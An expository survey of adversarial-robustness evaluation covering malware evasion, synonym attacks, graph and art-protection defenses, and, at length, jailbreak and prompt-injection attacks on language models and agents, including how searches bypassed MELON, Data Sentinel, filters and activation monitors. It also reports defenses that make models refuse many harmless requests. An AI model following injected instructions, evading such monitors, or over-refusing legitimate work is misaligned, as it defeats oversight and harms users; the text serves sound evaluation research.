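Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that limits the weight of each feature to force an attacker to change more of them. Pierazzi and colleagues capped the weights at 0.25, so lowering a score from 1 to below 0 takes at least five changes. They then attacked both detectors by copying code from harmless apps into malicious ones, where it was set up never to run. Every altered app that their software built evaded detection. Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes, but the finished apps were similar in size and other statistics to those that evaded DREBIN. They concluded that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

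However, they had checked only that the altered apps installed and started. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test, running the original and altered versions of each app on a real phone and comparing their error logs and system calls. They tested Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, two others called ADE and AdvDroidZero, and their own, also called DroidBreaker.

| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors | Kept its behavior |
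|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 (the paper gives both) |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Before the repairs, Pierazzi and colleagues' code built only 4 of 100 apps meant to evade DREBIN, and none of the four ran properly.

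If an attack's changes stop the malware from working, counting those apps as evasions makes the detector look weaker than it is. AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN 84% of the time, but Scano and colleagues estimate that the rate is 48% if they count only the apps that still work. The evidence that Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, can be evaded still holds up. DroidBreaker evaded both detectors every time, changing an average of one feature for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, and six changes are still easy to make.

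Tests in feature space can also be too weak. PAD-SMA combines an adversarially trained malware detector with a second network for detecting altered apps. In an earlier evaluation, 15 gradient-based attacks each succeeded against it less than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attribute the failure of such attacks partly to rounding. Gradient attacks produce fractional feature values, but an app either has a feature or doesn't. If an attack raises a feature from 0 to 0.4, ordinary rounding sets it back to 0.

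Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead rounded the most-changed features first, in the direction of the change, and stopped as soon as the detector misclassified the sample. This alone raised one attack's success rate against PAD-SMA from 8.25% to 36.82%. A new attack built around the same idea succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit. These results refuted the earlier robustness figure, but they don't show how often working malware would get past PAD-SMA, because the attacks were tested only in feature space.

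### Does feature-space robustness carry over?

Realistic attacks are slow. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured 45.3 seconds per example for an attack that alters Windows programs, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD on the programs' features. They tested whether training a model on the faster, unrealistic examples would help it resist the realistic attacks.

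Training on easily computed examples gave effective protection to a detector of botnet traffic, the network activity of hijacked computers. It helped text classifiers a little and malware detectors not at all, and adding more of these examples didn't change this. For malware, the examples changed the features in different directions from the realistic attack and stayed closer to the originals.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) also reports that gradient-based adversarial training did little against problem-space attacks, while training on changes that real programs can undergo worked well. The study ran this training in feature space to save computation, and checked only a handful of altered programs by running them. The results still suggest that robustness carries over only if the training attack resembles the real one.

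In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) round a program's features more coarsely and rely more on a second set of features when the detector is uncertain. They report that attacks succeed 31% to 37% of the time and that the defense takes only 1.76 times as long to run as an undefended detector.

Their threat model requires altered malware to keep working, but the attacks they list change features already extracted from the programs. These features include the share of a file made up of each of the 256 possible byte values. The shares must add up to 100%, so an attack that raises some without lowering others produces values that no real file could have. One of their attacks follows some rules of the Windows file format, but this doesn't show that the altered program would run.

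The tests also leave doubts about robustness in feature space. The defense uses rounding and randomness, which can mask gradients. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi passed gradients through the rounding step, but they list no attack that averages over the random draws. They attribute the defense's good result against one attack to "gradient disruption". Adversarial training was more robust in their tests, with an average attack success rate of 28.6% compared with 34.4% for their defense. Their evidence that the defense takes less compute to run is stronger than their evidence that it is robust to real malware.

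### When an attack changes the meaning of a text

In a word-substitution attack, a program replaces words in a text with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its label. TextFooler, for example, starts with the words that most affect the classifier's output and rejects a replacement if an automatic similarity score falls below a threshold.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set 4 as the minimum acceptable score. Texts altered by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70 respectively, and 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier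 changed its label from positive to negative, and a human reader might well agree with the new label.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker. They ran both versions against BERT, a widely used language model, trained for five tasks.

| Task | Original attack success | With stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
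| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (same task, more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

A test can also understate robustness if it counts invalid examples as successful attacks. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if every successful example is valid. Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews correctly and an attack changes its answer on 85 of them. If 60 of the altered reviews no longer mean the same thing, the attack has found only 25 real errors, and the measured accuracy should be 75% instead of 15%. A better attack might still find valid errors on those 60 reviews. A program can check whether a change to an image is within the budget, but people have to judge whether altered text keeps its meaning, at least for a sample.

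The stricter rules could also reject good synonyms and hide real errors. Removing only the rule on word similarity raised the success rate back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, so the result depends heavily on that threshold. The search method mattered less. On the short film reviews, GeneticAttack's search used over 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's, but raised the success rate under the stricter rules only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Neither search rewrote whole sentences, so these figures don't show that BERT would resist a careful paraphrase.

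Later studies also questioned the quality of these attacks. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that people tended to disagree that the new words kept the original meaning, for every attack tested. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common methods produced many invalid replacements, partly because a word can have several senses with different synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted TextFooler as a realistic attack, so these findings weaken their result for text.

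### Seven graph defenses

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A graph neural network classifies each node using information from its neighbors. In the Cora ML dataset, for example, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. An attacker adds or removes edges before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion). A budget limits how many edges the attacker may change.

In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 graph defenses in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They sorted the defenses by method and, before running any experiments, chose seven to attack, usually the most cited one in each category. They left out adversarial training. They also retuned the defenses to make them as robust as possible without lowering their ordinary accuracy.

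Researchers usually test a graph defense by computing an attack on an undefended network and applying it to the defended one. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared these transferred attacks with adaptive attacks, which are designed for each defense. They summarized accuracy over a range of attack budgets in a single score, which was 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks. When the attacker targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended network, and most of the others did only slightly better.

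The worst failure was SVD-GCN, which keeps only the main patterns of connections in a graph. This filters out most of the edges that standard attacks add, but edges to well-connected nodes tend to remain. An attack that favored such edges reduced accuracy on Cora ML to 9% by changing 5% of the edges after training. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, while breaking Jaccard-GCN, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes, took half an hour.

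Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs so that designers can try them on a new defense before building an adaptive attack. If any of these graphs removes the defense's advantage, the defense isn't robust. Passing all of them is much weaker evidence that it is. For example, SVD-GCN's lowest evasion score on graphs made for the other models was 0.25, on a scale where 0 matches a model that ignores the edges and 1 is perfect. An undefended network scored 0.21 under the attack designed for that network, so SVD-GCN would have looked like an improvement. But the attack designed for SVD-GCN reduced its score to 0.02.

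The study limits only the number of changed edges, so it doesn't establish which attacks are realistic. For example, a researcher can choose which works to cite but can't delete citations from other people's papers.

### When the defender makes the adversarial changes

Some artists protect their pictures with tools such as Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which add small adversarial changes before the pictures go online. The changes are meant to stop a forger from training an image generator to copy the artist's style. Here the artist is the defender, and the forger tries to remove the changes.

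*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested the three tools on pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists. The researchers trained one generator on protected pictures after simple processing, and another on unprotected pictures. For each of ten prompts per artist, five people compared an image from each generator and chose the better one, once for quality and once for style. If the protection had no effect, people would choose the image from the generator trained on protected pictures 50% of the time.

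The most effective method added random noise to the protected pictures and then ran them through an existing AI upscaler. For each protection tool, people chose forgeries made this way about 40% of the time or more for the median artist, so little of the protection remained. Glaze did poorly even without this step. With a different training program from the one in Glaze's original evaluation, people preferred 30% of the forged images, while the original results implied at most 10%.

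The raters were crowd workers because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Protection varied between artists and seemed strongest for those whose style the generator copied poorly even from unprotected pictures.

Purification often failed to protect classifiers because attackers could design changes that survived it. Here, though, the artist has to choose the changes first, and the forger can pick a cleaning method afterward. Hönig and colleagues told the tools' developers about their results before publication, and Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to resist these methods. The update can't protect pictures that forgers have already downloaded, and a forger can look for a new method to defeat it.

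## Testing jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to produce something its makers forbid, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can use tools to do things like send email or delete files. As Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) explain in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, a model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents as a single sequence of text. It cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only data.

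### What changes from images

An attack on an image classifier may change each pixel only by a set amount, such as 8/255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that jailbreaks have no such limit and no such clear test of success. The attacker may send any text, and someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful. People without expertise often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Some inputs that produce harmful text hardly count as attacks, such as a request to repeat a passage the user supplied. Companies also update their models without notice, so testers may not be able to repeat a result.

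Gradient attacks work less well on text. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. An attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it usually produces numbers that match no token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It tries a batch of replacements and keeps the one that most raises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. The original version used 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to find about 20 tokens. Skilled people often do better by trial and error, using role play, long conversations and persuasion, which are hard to express as a loss function.

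Designers have tried five main kinds of defense.

| Kind | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Mark untrusted text as data, or repeat the user's request after it | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training on attacks | Adjust the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers |
| Filters | Use a separate model to block suspicious inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
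| Hidden test signals | Run a secret check that a hijacked model should fail | Data Sentinel, MELON |
| Activation monitors | Look for signs of an attack in the model's internal values | JBShield, the probes Google uses for Gemini |

### Adaptive attacks before late 2025

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked models that relied mainly on their makers' safety training. They wrote a prompt template, adapted it to the model where necessary, and added 25 tokens at the end. They then changed a few of those tokens at random and kept any change that made the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeable word. For models that didn't reveal probabilities, they reused text that had worked on another model or wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, which some services allowed.

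These attacks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests for every model in the main results, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also succeeded every time on R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. The best earlier attack on R2D2 had succeeded 61% of the time, though on different requests. R2D2 was especially vulnerable to a template that included an example of the forbidden behavior.

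Circuit Breakers, also from 2024, trains a model to disrupt the internal patterns that lead to harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* describes it as effective "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and reached 100% success on both released models. That attack directly alters the numbers that represent the tokens, so it requires the model's parameters, and a user could not type the result into a chat window. Their success did not show whether ordinary text could also defeat the defense. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the defense also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4% to 38.5% on one test set.

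In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight prompt-injection defenses on 100 cases. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the harmful action, which a program can check. To get past a filter, they adapted GCG to minimize a weighted sum of two losses, one for controlling the agent and one for evading the filter, much like the combined attacks on image detectors. If the agent and the filter split text into different tokens, the attack alternated between the two goals. One filter's detection rate fell from 61% to 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

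In the end, attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense. On the more resistant agent, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time even without a defense, so a static test could barely measure what any defense added. The study's main limits are that the attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, and that both agents used small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

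### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, the broadest of these studies. They chose 12 defenses of the first four kinds in the table above and picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each. All their attackers repeat the same cycle of proposing texts, scoring how the defended system responds, and using the best texts so far to write better ones.

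- The gradient attacker used GCG, and only against RPO, because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case, and the researchers trained it on the results. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.
- The search attacker used one language model to rewrite promising texts, eight at a time, and another to score them from 1 to 10. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
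- The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks. The table shows attack success rates on 80 scenarios. The standard attack is a fixed template supplied with the benchmark.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
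|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

In the study's best-known comparison, search raised the attack success rate against Spotlighting from about 1% with the standard attack to over 95%. But the 1% was measured on a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training, and that training alone held the standard attack to 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly reduced the standard attack's success rate. The evidence against MetaSecAlign itself is clearer, because search raised the attack success rate from a reported 2% to 96%.

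Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based defenses add no robustness is too strong for that model. With 80 scenarios, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times would break GPT-5 Mini too, but this would also use more of the attacker's resources.

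The filters failed because the successful attacks looked like routine office procedures. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages. Two of the filters had already cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time and GCG succeeded 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, this time with ordinary text, and in every case tested against StruQ, usually by imitating instructions from the developer. Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to those of image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed attacks.

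MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a hidden request to summarize the material it has read. If both runs take the same action, MELON classifies the material as containing instructions. An automated search for attacks that used no information about this mechanism succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on a Llama model. With full details of the mechanism, the search found texts whose instructions applied only when the agent was working on the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

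Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and rejects the input if the detector doesn't return the key. An attack bypassed this without stealing the key, by redefining the user's task in a way that still let the detector repeat the key. The target model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

### What the human contest measured

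Each contest challenge gave participants a user's task and a harmful action to make the agent take. They could watch the agent work, but they didn't know whether it had a defense. Together, the participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded on 69% and the people together succeeded on all of them. But this compares a single run of the program with up to several hundred people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The result is better evidence for using many different attackers than for the claim that a typical skilled person outperforms the program.

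The contest also gives some evidence of how much harder a defense makes the attacker's task. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON, or about one in 9 compared with one in 250. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, however, the rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. These rates also depend on who took part and how hard they tried.

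Nasr and colleagues also tested the defenses on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank them. They gave their automated attackers a lot of computing power, because they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. The results therefore show that an attacker can break these defenses, but give less evidence about whether the computing power needed would deter a particular attacker.

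### Monitors that read internal values

Activation monitors are attractive because they add very little computation. They use a small classifier, called a probe, to read internal values that the model computes anyway. JBShield computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak from these values, and flags a prompt only if both are high. It had reported 0% attack success in some settings, but an attacker only has to lower one of the two scores to avoid being flagged.

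Derya and Sunar added JBShield's own harmful-content score to GCG's loss, along with a term that weakens the model's internal refusal signal. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings and 53.4% in its best setting. They then built a replacement that measures the refusal signal at several layers and token positions and flags unusual combinations. Their strongest attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This result is promising, but so far it comes from the designers' own test, and they acknowledge that other researchers have bypassed related statistical detectors.

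Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93. But it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the range for harmless ones. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) tests for this weakness with an adaptive attacker that queries the monitor or a substitute and is rewarded for evading it.

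Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a system in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Using the language model on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár, Engels and colleagues also tested their methods against automated adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that the methods don't greatly reduce the success rate of such attacks.

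This design also lets an attacker bypass the language model, since a prompt with a low enough probe score never reaches it. Bayoumi and colleagues found a similar problem in an early version of their own defense, which protected only prompts that a classifier considered risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The team removed the classifier and applied the defense to every prompt.

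### Layers and repeated attempts

Companies often combine several safeguards, much like the ensemble defenses for image classifiers. Suppose that two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, and that ρ is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two defenses each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. These figures apply to a fixed set of inputs, but a real attacker can write new ones for the combined system.

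Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small model and found no clear evidence that different pairs had different weaknesses. The same harmful requests tended to get through, largely because some requests are more likely to be answered whatever the defense. Under one attack, a separate guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%, and five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. A second attack, which rewrote its own prompts and used a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% their separate results had suggested. Testers therefore need to attack and measure the assembled system.

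Bayoumi and colleagues had more success with a simple combination of marking the user's text as data, adding a safety reminder, and having the same model review its answer in a fresh context. The table shows attack success rates on 300 harmful requests, with either one fixed prompt per request or an attacker model that had ten tries.

| Defense | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten tries |
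|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the reminder and Spotlighting appeared equally effective against the fixed prompts, but attackers given ten tries beat Spotlighting about twice as often as the reminder. The layered defense did best on both models. However, on harmless prompts written to look suspicious, it raised the false refusal rate from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

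Most of the increase on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defense on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't, compared with 11 for the fixed prompts. If the attempts were independent, ten attempts at 9.7% each would succeed at least once 64% of the time. The measured rate was 45.0%, so some requests must have been much harder than others. The attacker was a small model running on a consumer GPU, and a stronger one would probably do better.

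Newer models also do worse against persistent attackers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first try and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Overall success rates were similar against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT. The agents treated every round as a new conversation, so these figures don't show how well a defense that tracks repeated attempts would work.

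### When the judge is wrong

Most jailbreak studies use a language model as a judge of whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack on the model can also make the judge mislabel harmful replies as harmless, or harmless ones as harmful. Finally, a defense can use the judge itself, or a similar model, as a filter, and so block the replies that would count against it. Bayoumi and colleagues avoided the last problem by using different models to review the answers and score the attacks.

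A judge's false alarms matter more when an attacker gets several tries. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, an attacker who gets ten harmless replies still has an 18% chance of being scored as successful. Some of the increase between the fixed prompts and ten tries in the table above could therefore come from the judge, even though the same judge scored every test. Human reviewers should check a sample of the successes for false alarms and a sample of the failures for harmful replies that the judge missed.

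An attacker program can also score well without doing what the researchers want. In one run against StruQ, the program could choose both the prompt and the words the model had to output. It got a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the model repeat it too, but this showed little about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues found multiple false successes for Claude 2.1 when they inspected their results, so their 100% figure for that model is unreliable.

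Prompt injection is easier to judge than jailbreaking, because a program can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email. But the check has to cover the agent's actions as well as its final answer. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a defense can make the final answer safe while the agent's plans, memory or tool use remain compromised.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, is one of a group of designs in which the agent plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted material. CaMeL doesn't rely on recognizing an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send them to a colleague. The plan contains only those steps, so instructions hidden in the notes can't add a step that deletes files.

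Nasr and colleagues, five of whom had also worked on CaMeL, left these designs out of their main tests because the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They note that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the agent can't plan the steps without reading the email. A fixed plan alone also doesn't stop hidden text from distorting a summary the agent passes on.

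A fair test of such a design should include tasks where the agent's next step depends partly on what it reads, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The test should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete.

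## Public contests and automated attackers

Designers usually want their defense to survive, and they tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out that even a careful test is hard to interpret, because a defense that does well may not have faced the right attack. They see a contest as stronger evidence than a designer's own test but weaker than a proof, since independent teams attack the defense and have a reason to win. The other way to get an outside attack is to have a program search for one, which is cheaper than hiring a skilled team and can be repeated for every new defense.

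### How a contest's rules shape its result

The best-known contests for image classifiers are the *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) run by Mądry's group, the competition Kurakin and colleagues organized at the NIPS 2017 conference, and the one Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). More recent contests test language models.

| Contest | Who moves last | What attackers have | Reward |
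|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges | Attackers | Training code and network design at first, the whole model later | A place on a leaderboard |
| NIPS 2017 competition | Neither side | No access to the defenses | A ranking |
| Unrestricted contest (proposed) | Attackers | The whole model and its code | Half the prize money, with the other half for a defense that survives |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Attackers | The models' replies | Prizes |
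| Anthropic's public test, 2025 | Attackers | The model's replies | Cash prizes |
| Gray Swan's Arena, 2026 | Attackers | The agents' behavior | $300,000 in total |

### Secret weights, then public ones

In the summer of 2017, Mądry's group invited anyone to attack two adversarially trained networks. The group kept the weights secret, so entrants had to compute adversarial examples on their own copies and hope that they transferred to the originals. Each entrant sent in an altered version of all 10,000 test images, within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The group also published a hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that would have exposed any later change.

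While the model's weights were secret, the best attack submitted on MNIST reduced its accuracy to 92.76%. The group released the weights in October 2017 and opened a new leaderboard in November with its own white-box attacks, the strongest of which reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Over the next four years, outside researchers added a dozen better attacks, the best of which reduced accuracy to 88.00%.

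The secret-weights leaderboard for CIFAR-10 lists only the group's own attacks, the best of which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. When the group released the weights in December 2017, its ordinary 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and by August 2018 an outside researcher had reduced it to 44.71%. If the group had never released the weights, it could have cited a public challenge in which nobody got accuracy below 63%, although a standard attack with full access would have lowered it by another 16 points.

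The white-box phase is much better evidence. Years of attempts on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model lowered its accuracy by less than two points beyond the group's own best attack, which suggests that its robust accuracy at this budget is close to 88%. But the contest did not allow attackers to change the background of the digits, and Gilmer and colleagues reduced the same model's accuracy to 0% by doing so.

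### The NIPS 2017 competition

At NIPS 2017, attackers and defenders submitted programs by the same deadline. The organizers, from Google Brain, ran every attack on 5,000 new pictures and then ran every defense on the results. They picked a perturbation budget between 4/255 and 16/255 at random for each batch of 100 pictures and allowed about five seconds per picture. Attackers could not see or query the defenses, but three practice rounds let both sides improve their entries. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

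| Defense | Average accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy under the most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2nd place | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24th place | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline (56th) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The organizers ranked defenses by their average score across attacks, which rewards a defense for resisting weak attacks. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, and by that measure the defense in 24th place was the strongest. The last column still overstates how strong the defenses are, because it uses one attack for the whole test set instead of the best attack on each picture.

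The baseline did so badly partly because attackers could study it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced the model, reports that its developers released it after the first round, so entrants could compute white-box attacks on it. The team with the best untargeted attack built its adversarial examples using eight models, including this one.

The top defenses did well because attackers had no access to them. The winning team trained a network to remove adversarial noise, and Kurakin and colleagues note that defenses of this type fail when the attacker knows about them. The second-place team randomly resized and padded images. Athalye and colleagues later attacked this defense with full access and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

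The contest had not produced the strongest possible transfer attacks either. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a new attack on three of the top defenses and three baselines. The new attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack.

### A prize for never being wrong

Brown and colleagues wanted attackers to work after the defense was fixed, with full access to it and no limit on how much they changed a picture. They chose a task that is easy for people, telling birds from bicycles. A defense may leave a picture unlabeled, but it has to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker breaks it by submitting a single picture that a panel of people unanimously calls a bird or a bicycle and that the defense confidently gives the other label.

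The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Attackers would receive the other half in small prizes for each defense they broke. New entries would also have to withstand every adversarial picture already submitted, so a designer couldn't enter a copy of a broken defense.

Ahead of the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. An ordinary network classified 1.6% of the pictures correctly under one of them. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained model that scored 100% on all three, according to the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* repository. Brown and colleagues had warned that defenses would overfit to the fixed attacks, so this result was little evidence of how the model would do in the real contest. The repository still describes that contest as in preparation, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*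 page lists the repository's last change as September 2020.

### Contests for malware and language models

Malware contests can check that an altered program still works. In a 2019 contest, entrants received 50 malicious Windows programs and three machine-learning detectors to study. An evasion counted only if the altered program behaved like the original in a test environment. At least one entrant got all 50 programs past all three detectors.

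HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, asked people to make language models ignore their instructions and print a set phrase, which a program could check for. More than 2,800 people sent over 600,000 prompts to three models.

Anthropic has tested its constitutional classifiers in two rounds. These classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs, and are trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules. In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the prize of up to $15,000, but that version also refused many harmless requests.

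Anthropic then built a version that refused far less and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the test, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, has run public contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports the chief executive's account of the first contest. Contestants, the best of whom was a lawyer from Melbourne, broke models from every developer. They broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but usually no more than about a day.

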